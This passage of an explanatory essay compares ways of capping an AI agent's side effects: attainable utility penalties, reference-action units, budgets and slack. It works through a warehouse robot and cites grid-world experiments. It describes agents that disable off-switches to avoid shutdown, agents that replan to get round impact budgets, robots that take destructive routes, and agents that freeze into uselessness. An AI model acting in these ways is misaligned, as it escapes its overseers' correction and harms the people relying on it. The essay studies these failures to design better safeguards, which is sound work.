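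A mild action doesn't have this problem because its impact is also a difference, so the constant cancels there too. For this reason, Turner and colleagues prove invariance to both changes only when the scale is itself a penalty. The mild action's impact also depends on the same discount factor and time horizon as the plans' impacts, so changing either tends to affect both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio. These are good reasons to prefer a reference action, but the designer then has to choose one.

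### A budget in paperclips

Alexander Turner, writing as TurnTrout on the forum LessWrong in 2018, proposed a specific reference action. In his formal setup, every utility function takes values between 0 and 1, and an agent that has been switched off attains 0 for all of them. The impact of an action is a weighted sum of the changes in attainable utility, with more weight on functions that have shorter descriptions. The proposal then works as follows:

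1. The designers build a device that makes one paperclip, using a tiny amount of energy, whenever it receives a signal.
2. At every step, the agent estimates the impact it would have by sending the signal. This estimate is the unit.
3. Any action that the agent expects to raise the unit receives a penalty of 1.01, which is more than the whole task can be worth.
4. In case the paperclip turns out to be a bad choice, the agent can instead use the smallest non-zero impact among some 50 similar actions. It repeats this at each step and keeps the smallest unit it has ever calculated.
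5. The designers allow a budget of N units.

The purpose of the fourth step is to get a unit no larger than the impact of making a paperclip, even if it is a good deal smaller. The agent then ranks its plans by:

adjusted value = task value − ( sum of the impacts of all actions ) ÷ ( N × unit )

This formula has the form of an ordinary penalty with λ equal to 1/N, and it works as a limit because the task value cannot exceed 1. A plan that uses more than N units of impact has an adjusted value below zero. Waiting has no impact and a task value of at least zero, so the agent prefers to wait. The formula also penalizes impact below the limit, so a plan that uses half of the N units loses 0.5 from its value.

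As it stands, the formula lets an agent exceed its impact budget by replanning. Suppose pressing a button has some chance of completing a task, and each press uses a tenth of the budget. The agent would never plan to press it many times, but after each unsuccessful press it could make a new plan with a full budget, and so keep pressing indefinitely. TurnTrout therefore counts past impacts against every later plan that involves acting. The total resets only after a long period, and he suggests 100 years. He would start with a small N and raise it slowly, and *Penalizing Impact via Attainable Utility Preservation*, which announced the later AUP experiments, reports experimental support for this.

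In the post's example, an agent's task is to paint the square beside it, which it can do by knocking over a bucket. It can also enter a closet through a one-way door. There are four equally weighted auxiliary goals: the square is painted, the square is unpainted, the agent is in the closet, and the agent is outside it. N is 1 and the unit is 0.5. Knocking over the bucket makes one goal unattainable, which is an impact of 1/4. Dividing by 0.5 gives 1/2, so the adjusted value is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. Entering the closet makes two goals unattainable and paints nothing, so its adjusted value is 0 − 1 = −1. The agent paints the square and then stops.

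In another example, the agent believes there is a 95% chance that a person will switch it off. In those cases, disabling the switch would raise each of three auxiliary utilities from 0 to 1, so its impact is 0.95. Divided by the unit of 0.5, this is 1.9, which exceeds the budget, so the agent leaves the switch alone. If the unit were 1, disabling the switch would use only 0.95 of the budget, and the limit would no longer rule it out. Doubling N would have the same effect. TurnTrout expects this not to matter in practice, because the impact of avoiding shutdown should be far larger than a cautious budget. That is plausible when the unit is based on something as small as a paperclip, but the protection depends on how small the unit is.

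### The warehouse in units

In the warehouse example, the unit of impact depends on the reference action. Suppose the operators choose "move one pallet a metre to the side", which makes one later job slightly slower and reduces its value from 10 points to 9.5. The unit is then 0.5. If they instead choose to move a heavier pallet, which reduces the value by 1 point, the unit is 1.

| Plan | Task value | Loss in points | Loss in units of 0.5 | Loss in units of 1 |
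|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: go round | 6 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| B: shove shelves aside | 8 | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| C: cut through a wall | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 |

With a budget of 10 units, only Plan A passes in the first case. In the second case, the same three plans all pass under the same budget, and a robot that picks the permitted plan with the highest task value cuts through the wall. A budget of 10 units is a limit of 5 points or 10 points, depending on the pallet, so N sets a limit only if the specification also includes the reference action.

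TurnTrout's formula is less sensitive here because it also penalizes impact within the budget. With task values rescaled so that 10 becomes 1, and a unit of 1, Plan A has an adjusted value of 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, while B and C both come to zero, so the robot still goes round. It switches to Plan C only when the unit exceeds 2. At 2.5, the adjusted values of A, B and C are 0.52, 0.48 and 0.6. Penalizing impact reduces the effect of a bad reference action without removing it, and brings back some of the dependence on task reward that a plain limit avoids.

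A reference action guards against rescaling only if the designer rescales all the goals together. Suppose moving the light pallet affects only the fourth job, and someone multiplies the reward for that job alone by ten. The unit rises from 0.5 to 5 points. Plan B's losses on the four jobs change from 1, 1, 3 and 3 points to 1, 1, 3 and 30, so its total rises from 8 points to 35. Measured in units, however, its impact falls from 16 to 7, which is within the budget. Plan C, like the pallet, affects only the fourth job, so its impact is still 20 units. A reference action therefore works best for measuring plans that affect the same goals as it does, in roughly the same proportions. Making a paperclip uses a little of a resource that nearly every goal needs, so it is a better choice in this respect than moving a pallet in a particular aisle.

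One advantage over shares is that adding irrelevant jobs to the list has no effect. Lengthening the list from four jobs to forty cuts Plan C's share to 2.5% but leaves its impact at 20 units. Someone who wanted Plan C to pass would have to add jobs that the reference action disturbs. Five new jobs that each lose 0.5 points when the pallet moves would raise the unit to 3 points and bring Plan C down to 3.3 units.

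### The AUP experiments

In their 2019 grid worlds, Turner and colleagues used total attainable utility as the scale for every AUP agent, so the experiments test normalization but not a reference action. There were five worlds, each with one side effect to avoid. An episode ended when the agent reached its goal or after 20 steps. For each trial, the researchers generated auxiliary goals by giving every state a random reward between 0 and 1. The agent learned over 6,000 episodes, moving at random in the first 4,000. It earned 1 point for completing the task. The researchers deducted 2 points from its score if it caused the side effect, but the agent did not see this deduction. The default settings were λ = 0.67, γ = 0.996 and 30 auxiliary goals.

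They compared full AUP, which predicts nine steps ahead, with relative reachability, an agent without any penalty, and four altered versions of AUP:

| World | Side effect to avoid | Agents that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Pushing a crate into a corner | No penalty |
| Damage | Bumping into a person who is pacing up and down | No penalty |
| Correction | Disabling the off-switch | No penalty; relative reachability; AUP without prediction; AUP with the starting state as baseline; AUP counting only losses |
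| Offset | Rescuing a vase, then putting it back on the conveyor belt | Relative reachability; AUP with "never acted" as baseline |
| Interference | Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | AUP with the starting state as baseline |

Full AUP succeeded in all five. Turner and colleagues expect relative reachability would also succeed if it used their baseline and counted gains as well as losses. They therefore credit these design choices more than AUP's use of auxiliary goals instead of states.

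They also varied the settings of the version without prediction. In the Options world, side effects began to appear as λ became small. No agent with λ above 1 ever finished by reaching its goal, because ending the episode left an adjusted reward of 1 − λ, which is negative. Losing every auxiliary goal makes the penalty exactly equal to the scale, so this result holds for any set of random goals. At the default setting, the adjusted reward is 0.33, so the agent still gains by reaching its goal.

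This threshold is good evidence that the normalization works as intended. The auxiliary goals were random and the worlds differed, yet the designer could know in advance where the agent would stop being useful. With a task reward of c instead of 1, the threshold would be c, in line with the proof by Turner and colleagues that λ must grow in proportion to the task reward to keep behaviour the same. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) suggests that the designer lower λ until the agent becomes effective, which reduces the risk of deploying one that is not cautious enough.

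In the off-switch world, the version without prediction receives only a very small penalty for disabling the switch, and it left the switch alone only when λ was above 1. It probably did so because the goal behind the switch was no longer worth reaching at those values. An observer who saw only the behaviour could easily conclude that the agent had learned to respect the switch.

The experiments also provide little evidence about budgets. At λ = 0.67, a single action that destroyed every auxiliary option would incur a penalty of 0.67 points, less than the 1 point for completing the task. In TurnTrout's terms, the budget was about one and a half times the impact of destroying every auxiliary option. The agent avoided pushing the crate into the corner because it could reach the goal another way with a smaller penalty. The results therefore show that a normalized penalty can steer an agent towards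 the less damaging of two routes, but not what happens when every route to the goal is damaging, which is when a limit matters most.

### Leaving out the scale

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli applied AUP to SafeLife, where the grid has billions of possible states instead of dozens. They dropped the scaling term and averaged the penalty over the auxiliary goals:

adjusted reward = task reward − ( λ ÷ number of goals ) × Σᵢ | Qᵢ(acting) − Qᵢ(doing nothing) |

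Averaging stops the penalty from growing just because the list is longer, but it doesn't adjust for the size of the rewards. Most of these experiments used a single auxiliary goal. A small neural network, trained on 100,000 steps of random exploration, compressed each view of the grid into one number, which served as the reward. The paper notes that auxiliary rewards are not comparable from one trial to another. The same λ could therefore be stricter in one trial than in the next.

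The researchers raised λ gradually during training, from 0.001 to 0.1. If λ is too large early on, the agent has no time to adjust what it has learned and avoids the penalty by doing nothing. They also tried final values of 0.5, 1 and 5. The agent was more cautious at 0.5 and stopped moving altogether at 1 and 5. In the small grid worlds, a designer could work out beforehand that the agent would stop finishing its task at λ = 1, but in SafeLife the researchers had to find the corresponding value by trial and error.

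The researchers tuned the settings on one easy building task and reused them on three others. On the tuning task, AUP's side effects were 28% of those of the same learning algorithm without a penalty. On the others they were about 75%, 63% and 39%. The 39% came from the task with random changes in the environment, where AUP also earned 11% more reward. These useful reductions show that AUP can work without a scale when someone tunes λ, but the tasks differ in too many ways to tell how much of the variation comes from the missing scale. A reviewer for the conference NeurIPS was similarly concerned about sensitivity to the settings and asked how the researchers had chosen them. The reviewer also asked whether the AUP penalty would be a good measure of how well the agent avoids side effects. Setting a limit on the penalty assumes that it is, but the researchers scored side effects separately,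 by how far certain patterns ended up from where they would have been.

Tuning λ can compensate for a missing scale because someone keeps changing λ until the agent behaves acceptably. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* omits the scale because its method adjusts λ while the system runs. A limit fixed in advance isn't adjusted this way, so its unit has to be right from the start.

### When the unit fails

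A very small unit makes every impact look large. If the robot estimates the impact of moving a pallet at 0.01 points instead of 0.5, Plan A's impact becomes 200 units and no plan passes. If the unit is exactly zero, TurnTrout's rule gives every action other than waiting the penalty of 1.01. He recognizes that small denominators are generally a bad idea but thinks they are acceptable here. Underestimating the unit at least makes the agent too cautious rather than too permissive, but taking the smallest of 50 estimates makes an underestimate more likely. If 49 of them lie between 0.4 and 0.6 and the fiftieth is mistakenly 0.02, the unit becomes 0.02. Because the agent keeps the smallest unit it has ever calculated, one such mistake can permanently prevent it from acting.

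Without that rule, the unit would change with the situation. If the warehouse filled up until moving a pallet blocked an aisle and had an impact of 2 points, a budget of 10 units would equal 20 points. The robot would then be allowed to cut through the wall, although operators presumably want it to be most careful when the warehouse is full. Keeping the smallest unit prevents this but can make the budget too strict. If the warehouse is nearly empty one weekend and moving a pallet has an impact of only 0.05 points, Plan A's impact will be 40 units from then on, even after the warehouse fills up again. The total attainable utility also changes over time. A new contract that adds 40 points from jobs the plans don't affect halves each plan's impact as a share of the total.

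The penalty for raising the unit is meant to stop the agent from inflating its own budget, but it applies to any action that the agent expects to raise the unit. For example, a robot that put a crate in a narrow aisle would raise the unit by making pallets there harder to move. The penalty would rule this out however small the increase, even if the crate belonged there.

The number of units can also depend on how finely the designer divides the plan. Suppose the robot pushes some shelves aside to get through and then puts them back. If this counts as one action, nothing has changed by the end, so the impact is zero. If it counts as two, the robot first removes 8 points of attainable utility and then restores them. A measure that counts all change gives a total of 16 points, or 32 units of 0.5. TurnTrout shows that finer divisions can only raise the total, while the reference action still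 counts as one. He later reported a tentative reformulation that would remove this effect.

A more basic objection came from a reader of the 2018 post. People may understand and accept the reference action, while almost anything else the agent does makes them slightly more likely to switch it off. Being switched off removes all attainable utility, so even a slightly higher chance of it can have more impact than making a paperclip. If making the paperclip has an impact of 0.0001 and some useful action raises the chance of shutdown by one percentage point, that action has an impact of about 0.01, or 100 units. Using the smallest impact among 50 similar actions as the unit does not help, because it protects only against a unit that is too large.

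TurnTrout regards much of this as an advantage, since it gives the agent a reason to avoid anything people might disapprove of. He also calculates the unit from immediate effects only, to keep the noise about shutdown out of it. But the impacts of the agent's plans include long-term effects, so the noise remains in the numerator even though he has removed it from the denominator. The reader objects that an agent under such a limit may be safe mainly because it can do almost nothing, and the arithmetic seems to me to support this. The reader adds that a penalty of 1.01 on every action would meet nearly all the requirements TurnTrout set for a good impact measure.

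Both scales have a problem when a task ends. Suppose the warehouse robot switches itself off after delivering the crate. It can then do none of the four later jobs, so its loss is 40 points, or 80 units of 0.5, whichever route it took. A limit that compares the situation after the plan with the baseline therefore does not distinguish going round the wall from cutting through it. AUP partly avoids this by penalizing each step separately, so damage along the way still counts before the final penalty for ending the episode. The operators may have lost nothing from the shutdown, because another robot can do the jobs.

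The loss disappears if the robot would have been switched off anyway. In TurnTrout's example with a 95% chance of shutdown, an agent that switches itself off uses only a tenth of its budget, because it gives up something only in the remaining 5% of cases. But an expected shutdown also shrinks the scale. With γ at 0.996, a goal that gives 1 point per step is worth 250 to an agent that keeps running and 1 to an agent with a single step left, so a change of half a point is 0.2% of the first figure and 50% of the second. The effect is more extreme with a reference action. If the agent is certain that it will be off by the end of the period whatever it does, making a paperclip has no long-term impact, so the unit is zero and the agent does nothing.

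## How large the limit should be

Once the designer has a unit, the limit has to lie above the impact of plans that people would accept and below the impact of plans they would call disastrous. If every acceptable plan in the warehouse reduced the value of later jobs by at most 5%, and every disastrous one reduced it by at least 60%, almost any limit in between would work. The exact number matters more when the two groups are close together. Pushing the shelves aside reduces the value of later jobs by 20% and cutting through the wall reduces it by 25%, so operators who accept the first and refuse the second have to set the limit between 20% and 25%.

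TurnTrout (2020), in *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?*, studies how to choose a setting inside such a gap. He imagines a robot that fetches the pinkest object it can find. An object's pinkness stands for a plan's value, and its distance stands for the plan's impact. He assumes that all the dangerous objects are far away. The designer gives the robot an allowance, R. Under a limit, R is the most impact that a plan may have. Under a penalty, the robot subtracts impact ÷ R from each plan's value, so raising R lowers the penalty weight, λ = 1 ÷ R. Under either rule, the robot does nothing if R is small enough and carries out the most valuable plan, whatever the damage, if R is large enough. Between these extremes, the two rules differ in which plans they pick.

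### What each rule picks in the warehouse

The table below scores tasks from 0 to 10 and gives losses as fractions of the 40 points of later value. A weight of 20 therefore takes 0.2 points off a plan's score for each 1% of that later value lost.

| Plan | Task value | Loss | Limits that select it | Penalty weights that select it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0% | Below 5% | Above 120 |
| A: go round | 6 | 5% | 5% to just under 20% | Between 20 and 120 |
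| B: shove shelves aside | 8 | 20% | 20% to just under 25% | None |
| C: cut through a wall | 10 | 25% | 25% and above | Below 20 |

Plan B beats Plan A only if the weight is below about 13, because B offers 2 more points of task value for 15 percentage points more loss. It beats Plan C only if the weight is above 40, because C offers another 2 points for only 5 percentage points more loss. So no weight makes B the best plan. At a weight of 20, A and C tie with a score of 5 each, and B scores 4.

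Suppose the operators start at a weight of 100 and keep lowering it because they want more from the robot than Plan A delivers. The robot keeps taking the long way round until the weight reaches 20, and they cannot tell from its behaviour that the next reduction will send it through the wall. If they gradually raised a limit instead, the robot would switch to Plan B first, and they could stop there.

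TurnTrout proves that any plan that wins under some penalty also wins under a limit equal to the plan's own impact. A more valuable plan within that limit would have no more impact, so it would have won under the penalty too. But some plans that win under a limit do not win under any penalty, and Plan B is one of them. On a graph with loss along the bottom and task value up the side, a penalty can select only plans that touch a string stretched tightly over the top of all the points. The string is straight between A and C, and at a loss of 20% its height is 9. Plan B has a value of 8, so it sits in a dip below the string, and it would need a value above 9 for some weight to select it alone. Ramirez and colleagues describe the same restriction for neural networks. They add that a designer cannot easily check for such a dip beforehand, because that requires knowing the trade-off near the limit,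 which means solving the constrained problem first.

Skipping B may not be a mistake. If the operators really would exchange later options for task value at a fixed rate, B is never their best choice, because any rate that makes B's extra damage over A worthwhile also makes C's small further damage worthwhile. Being able to select B matters only if the operators would not accept the hole in the wall for any gain in task value, and in that case a fixed rate misdescribes what they want.

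TurnTrout prefers the penalty, partly because it accounts for diminishing returns. His example is someone choosing between mowing a lawn, which pays $20 for one hour, and a newspaper round, which pays $45 for four hours. Someone who values an hour at $10 should mow the lawn. The round pays $11.25 an hour on average, but it brings in only $25 more than mowing for three more hours of work, or about $8.33 an hour. A penalty builds in this comparison, while a limit of four hours would lead to the newspaper round regardless of what an hour is worth.

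In the warehouse, too, a robot with a limit of 24% pushes the shelves aside even if the operators would have been content with Plan A, because a limit gives it no reason to leave any of the allowance unused. A specification can combine the two rules. With a limit of 24% and a weight of 30, the robot takes Plan A. If someone later lowers the weight to 10, it takes Plan B, but no weight can make it take Plan C.

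### The price implied by a limit

In some problems, a limit and a penalty lead to the same behavior. Suppose the robot could choose any level of loss, and its task value were twice the square root of the percentage lost. A loss of 4% would give 4 points, 16% would give 8, and 25% would give 10. Under a limit of 16%, the robot loses the full 16% and gets 8 points. One more percentage point of loss would add about a quarter of a point. If the designer replaces the limit with a penalty of 0.25 points per percentage point (a weight of 25 in the units of the table), the robot again stops at 16%, because beyond that level extra loss adds less task value than the penalty takes away.

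Economists and mathematicians call λ a Lagrange multiplier. Lindner and colleagues suggest that a designer could interpret it as such and use it to communicate a constraint to the system. Turner and colleagues interpret λ more loosely, as an expression of how badly the designer thinks the task reward may be misspecified. The first interpretation is more useful for setting a number, because it is easier to debate whether 16% is too much than how much to mistrust the task reward.

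However, the weight matches the limit only for the task values used to calculate it. If those values all double, the same weight of 25 allows a loss of 64%. The match also depends on the trade-off having the right shape, with each further percentage point of loss adding less task value than the one before, as it does here. In the warehouse, the step from B to C adds more task value per percentage point than the step from A to B, so no weight corresponds to a limit of 20%. Ramirez and colleagues show that even the exact multiplier can fail. In their cosine example, the multiplier at the constrained answer exists and has a simple formula, but using it as the penalty weight still gives one of the two extremes.

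A weight that works for one set of plans may also fail when the set changes. With a weight of 25, the warehouse robot normally goes round the obstacles. If a fallen rack blocks that route, the remaining options are Plan B, which scores 3, Plan C, which scores 3.75, and waiting, which scores 0. The robot therefore chooses Plan C and cuts through the wall. Under a limit of 10%, it would wait. The operators may not like that either, because the crate would be in the wrong place, but the wall would be intact.

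### The buffer before the first catastrophe

A designer who raises the allowance wants the robot to find an acceptable plan well before it might choose a catastrophic one. TurnTrout measures this margin as a proportion. Let R₁ be an allowance by which the robot is sure to have found a satisfactory plan, and R₂ the lowest allowance at which it might choose a catastrophe. If R₂ is at least (1 + α) times R₁, the buffer is α. A buffer of 1 means that the allowance can double from R₁ before there is any danger, and a buffer of 2 means that it can triple.

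Working out R₁ and R₂ exactly would require comparing every plan the robot could think of. He shows that, for a penalty, four numbers are enough to guarantee a buffer: the impact of the smallest catastrophe, the largest impact of any reasonable plan, and the utilities of the best and worst reasonable plans. Utility is task value on a scale from 0 to 1. A plan is not reasonable if another plan achieves at least as much with less impact, because the robot would never choose it. The argument has two steps.

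1. The best reasonable plan loses at most (largest reasonable impact ÷ R) to the penalty. Once this is no more than the spread in utility between the best and worst reasonable plans, the best one beats every plan that achieves too little to be reasonable. So R₁ = largest reasonable impact ÷ spread.
2. A catastrophe can be worth at most 1 more than doing nothing, and it loses at least (smallest catastrophic impact ÷ R) to the penalty. It therefore cannot win while R is below the smallest catastrophic impact, which is R₂.

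Requiring R₂ to be at least 1 + α times R₁ gives his simple criterion:

smallest catastrophic impact ÷ largest reasonable impact ≥ (1 + buffer) ÷ spread in utility among reasonable plans

In his example, every catastrophe has at least 10 times the impact of any reasonable plan, and the best reasonable plan is worth 0.3 more than the worst. Since 10 × 0.3 = 3, the criterion guarantees a buffer of 2. If the largest reasonable impact is 1 unit, the designer can set R between about 3.3 and 10 units (a weight between 0.3 and 0.1) and expect a satisfactory plan on the first attempt.

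The guarantee improves if the designer compares the catastrophe with the worst reasonable plan rather than with doing nothing. If that plan has a utility of 0.4, a catastrophe can add at most 0.6 in utility, and it adds at least 9 units of impact. The agent therefore cannot prefer the catastrophe until R reaches 9 ÷ 0.6 = 15, which is 4.5 times the starting point of 3.3. TurnTrout calls this a buffer of 4.5, but he defines the ratio as 1 plus the buffer, so the buffer is 3.5.

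The calculation is shorter for a limit. Any plan, reasonable or catastrophic, becomes available when the limit reaches its impact. A ratio of 10 therefore gives a buffer of at least 9, whatever the plans' utilities. This guarantee is stronger than the penalty's, although the penalty's actual margin can be wider. In the warehouse, Plan A first appears at a weight of 120 and Plan C at 20, a factor of six. With a limit, they first appear at 5% and 25%, a factor of five.

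Whether a penalty or a limit leaves the wider margin depends on how much the acceptable plan achieves. Suppose a robot can do nothing, carry out one acceptable plan, or cause a catastrophe with ten times the plan's impact. The penalty leaves the wider margin if the acceptable plan achieves more than about 53% of what the catastrophe would. If it achieves only 10%, the penalty's margin disappears, because both plans offer the same value per unit of impact and become attractive at the same penalty strength. A penalty therefore works best when a mild plan can achieve most of the goal, and a limit is more useful when mild plans achieve little.

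The simple criterion can also fail to give a guarantee when a margin exists. If the operators treat A and B as reasonable and C as the catastrophe, the ratio of impacts is 25 ÷ 20 = 1.25 and the spread in utility is 0.2. Their product is 0.25, below the 1 needed for any buffer, yet the robot chooses Plan A over a wide range of weights. The criterion allows for the worst arrangement of plans consistent with the four numbers, so meeting it proves that a setting is safe, but a setting that fails it may still be safe.

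Measuring loss as a share further restricts the ratio between a catastrophe's impact and a reasonable plan's, because a share cannot exceed 100%. For a ratio of 10, reasonable plans must lose no more than 10%, and for a plan that loses the full 10%, only the complete loss of every option is ten times worse. If a useful plan needs to lose 30%, no catastrophe can measure more than about 3.3 times as high. Measuring loss in units of a reference action removes this ceiling if the unit is fixed in advance and the attainable utilities have no upper bound.

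### Very valuable and very harmful plans

Donald Hobson objected in a comment on TurnTrout's post that a penalty could allow a plan with 10⁵⁰ units of impact if it had 10¹⁰⁰⁰ units of utility. He did not want anyone to run such a plan, since it would probably involve taking over the universe, so he concluded that a constraint was better. TurnTrout replied that utility lies between 0 and 1, so no plan can have that much of it, and that the penalty is safe if the buffer criterion holds. He added that there are theoretical reasons to avoid constraints but did not give them in the exchange.

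Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) had already made the same choice in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*. Their agent maximizes task utility minus a weighted penalty. They bound the utility but not the penalty, so that a huge gain cannot justify a huge impact. They also want the agent to be able to get close to the bound fairly easily. This condition matters for the margin, because an agent that can achieve 95% of the maximum by mild means has at most 5% to gain from drastic ones.

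The reply answers Hobson's example, but a bound on utility protects people only if the weight is high enough relative to that bound. Plan C in the warehouse has the highest value on a bounded scale, and the robot still chooses it at weights below 20. To rule it out whatever else is available, the operators need a weight above the maximum task value divided by the smallest catastrophic loss, which is 10 ÷ 0.25 = 40. Above 40, no plan that loses 25% or more can beat waiting. Between 20 and 40, the robot rejects Plan C only because Plan A is available, as the example of the fallen rack showed.

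A penalty weight above 40 gives the same protection against Plan C as a limit just under 25%, but it is stricter about other plans. With the rack in the way, the operators might be willing to accept Plan B. Its score is 8 − 0.2λ, which is also negative at any weight above 40, so the robot waits. At any weight below 40, Plan C beats both Plan B and waiting. No weight therefore makes the robot prefer Plan B. A limit between 20% and 25% allows Plan B and rules out Plan C, so the robot delivers the crate without making a hole in the wall.

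### Loosening step by step

Usually nobody knows the four numbers in advance. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* points out that AUP offers no principled way to choose λ for a given safety target. The usual procedure, which Turner and colleagues also recommend for AUP, is to start with a setting so strict that the system does nothing, then loosen it gradually and stop as soon as the system does something useful.

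Armstrong and Levinstein doubt that this is safe. The useful range between "does nothing" and "dangerous" may be very narrow, though people tend to imagine it as wide. A designer could take a million steps while the AI does nothing, then skip the useful range with the next step. Lindner and colleagues argue that if the designer lowers λ by a fixed amount each time, the search may always jump from a value that produces inaction to one that produces unsafe behaviour, and that other common tuning methods have the same problem.

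This can easily happen in the warehouse. If the operators start at a weight of 250 and subtract 120 each time, the robot waits at 250 and 130, then cuts through the wall at 10. The operators skip Plan A's range, which runs from 120 down to 20.

An experiment by Ramirez and colleagues shows how narrow the useful range can be. They trained a classifier that was required to assign one class an average probability of at least 70%, and tried 20 penalty coefficients spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the probability near 50%, and the largest of these, a coefficient of 1, raised it only to 54%. The six largest raised it to 75% or more. A designer who started strict and worked down would have gone from exceeding the requirement at a coefficient of about 2 to missing it by 16 percentage points at the next value. A finer search might have found a coefficient that gave 70%, as the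 researchers acknowledge. Of the coefficients that met the requirement, the one closest to the target gave an accuracy of 74%, compared with 84% for a method that adjusted the coefficient during training. The task did not involve side effects, so the experiment is evidence about penalties in general, not about how near catastrophes tend to be.

TurnTrout answers with an exercise. A team has proved that its system has a buffer of 1, and it plans to start with R = 1 and increase R modestly. The reader has five minutes to work out why this may still be unsafe. The buffer is only a proportion, so it guarantees that the dangerous allowance is at least twice the useful one, but not that either is larger than 1. The first setting could therefore already permit a catastrophe. The team needs a small unit of impact, such as the impact of making one paperclip, both as its starting point and as the size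 of each step.

With such a unit, a buffer of 1 is enough. The first step doubles the allowance, from one paperclip to two, and each later step increases it by a smaller proportion. The search therefore cannot jump over a range whose upper end is twice its lower end, provided that one paperclip is itself a safe starting point. However, the search can be very slow. If the useful allowance is a million paperclips, the team has to test the system a million times. Doubling the allowance each time gives the same guarantee in about 20 tests, because no step exceeds a factor of two.

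Neither method helps if the buffer is smaller than the team believes. In the warehouse, if the operators start with a limit of 1% and keep doubling it, they reach Plan A at 8%. If Plan A is inadequate and they continue, they try 16%, where the robot still goes round, and then 32%, where it cuts through the wall. Plan B's range is only 20% to 25%, so to be sure of finding it they would have to raise the limit by less than a quarter each time.

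Armstrong and Levinstein have a more serious worry, that there may be no useful range at all. If it becomes clear that the AI has done something, people may report it and comment on it, and this could affect economic policy, philosophy or the future development of AI. The AI would then have to do nothing or have a large impact. This objection is stronger against measures that cover more of the world in order to catch unforeseen losses. Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty compares the whole world with one in which nobody ever switched the AI on, using up to billions of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. News coverage could change many of these. But a newspaper article about the warehouse robot would leave the four later jobs as easy as before, so it would not affect a measure restricted to those jobs.

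### Finding the smallest catastrophe

Three of the four numbers in the buffer criterion describe plans that the designers want, so the designers can estimate them by measuring examples. The fourth, the smallest catastrophic impact, is much harder to establish because it depends on every plan the system might find, including plans nobody has thought of. The designers need to know only how small the measured impact of a catastrophe can be, not how bad the worst catastrophe would be.

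Lindner and colleagues describe testing that could help, in which a designer tries the system in environments that increasingly resemble the real one and corrects the impact measure at each stage. For a system that trades financial assets, this could mean running it on historical data and then on deliberately extreme inputs. Past incidents could also help designers set the limit. If Professor Baude had permanently lost his notes and regarded that as a disaster, the limit for a similar assistant would have to be lower than the measured impact of deleting them.

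Tests can show that a limit is too high, but they can't prove that a limit is safe. If testers find a disaster with a loss of 25%, the smallest disaster has a loss of 25% or less. A smaller one may still exist even if they never find it, especially if the deployed system searches through more plans than they did.

A verifier could in principle do better by checking, within its world model, that no plan under the limit causes any of a list of named harms, which would give a real lower bound for those harms. But a designer with a complete list of harms could simply forbid them and would hardly need a limit on option loss. The limit is mainly for harms missing from the list, and for these the designer must rely on the argument that anything disastrous would also destroy many measured options. TurnTrout accepts that reasoning about the ratio between catastrophes and reasonable plans will remain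 informal, but he still considers it an improvement because designers are at least estimating the right quantity instead of assuming that the penalty is probably severe enough.

The analysis assumes that the measure gives catastrophes a high impact. But in the chemical plant that Lindner and colleagues describe, measuring waste by mass gives the catastrophe a lower impact than the reasonable plan. The catastrophe produces 90 kilograms of poison and the plan produces 110 kilograms of oxygen, so the ratio is about 0.8 and there is no gap in which to place a limit.

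Designers can therefore use the same ratio to compare measures before they choose a limit. Plan C has only 1.25 times the impact of Plan B when the warehouse operators measure the total loss, but 3.3 times the impact when they measure the loss on the worst-affected job. With the second measure, even a penalty can lead the system to choose Plan B, if its weight is between about 3 and 10.

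## Keeping the intended task possible

With a limit below 5%, the warehouse robot does no damage because it never delivers the crate. A limit is feasible if at least one policy does the task well enough and stays within it. To check this, the operators need a second number, the lowest task value they would accept. They can then find the tightest feasible limit by solving:

minimize option loss, subject to task value ≥ the adequate level

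| Adequate task value | Plans that are good enough | Tightest feasible limit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 or less | A, B and C | 5% |
| Above 6, up to 8 | B and C | 20% |
| Above 8, up to 10 | C | 25% |
| Above 10 | None | None |

Requiring a task value of 8 instead of 6 quadruples the loss the operators have to allow. People may therefore disagree about the limit because they disagree about how good the delivery has to be.

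The answer also depends on whether the limit applies to the expected loss. If it does, the robot can toss a coin to choose between Plans A and C. Its expected task value is then 8 and its expected loss is 15%, less than Plan B's 20%. But half the time it cuts through the wall. Operators who would never accept the hole have to apply the limit to every outcome.

### Putting the task first

Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, start from task performance instead of a limit on side effects. Their planner finds the best task performance, keeps every policy that falls short of it by no more than a set amount, called the slack, and chooses the one whose side effects are least harmful. They measure harm by a penalty that the agent learns from feedback, such as a person's approval or disapproval of its actions, so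 they do not measure option loss directly.

If the warehouse robot minimizes option loss in this way, a slack of 0 leads to Plan C, a slack of 2 to Plan B and a slack of 4 to Plan A. A slack of 4 below the best value of 10 sets the same minimum as an adequate level of 6, so the calculation in the table applies. The two differ when the best plan changes, because slack is measured from the best value and an adequate level is fixed. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) compares a traveller who wants to arrive within 30 minutes with one who wants to arrive at most 20% later than the fastest possible time, a requirement that depends on what else is possible.

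This dependence can be harmful. Suppose the warehouse robot gains access to a forklift, which makes possible a Plan D with a task value of 14 and a loss of 60%. A slack of 4 now requires a task value of at least 10, which rules out Plans A and B. The robot therefore cuts through the wall, although Plan A is still available and was good enough before the robot had the forklift. With a fixed adequate level of 6, it would still go round.

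Saisubramanian and colleagues put the task first for practical reasons. The task and the side effects may be measured in different units, such as minutes and the cost of cleaning a rug. A user may also prefer a little dirt on the rug to a robot that takes ten times as long. They consider only side effects that are undesirable but not safety-critical, and they accept that the priorities may have to change for more serious ones.

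### Estimating the slack

Users can choose the slack themselves, but the researchers also give an algorithm for finding the smallest slack that avoids side effects altogether:

1. Solve the task while ignoring side effects, and record the expected value.
2. Disable every action that has a side effect.
3. Solve the task again with the actions that remain.
4. Return the difference between the two values, or infinity if no solution remains.

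If a robot needs 20 moves to push a box across a rug and 23 to push it around the rug, the slack is 3 moves. With any less, the planner would have to reject every route that avoids the rug. This figure is reliable only if the planner solves both routing problems exactly and knows which actions have side effects.

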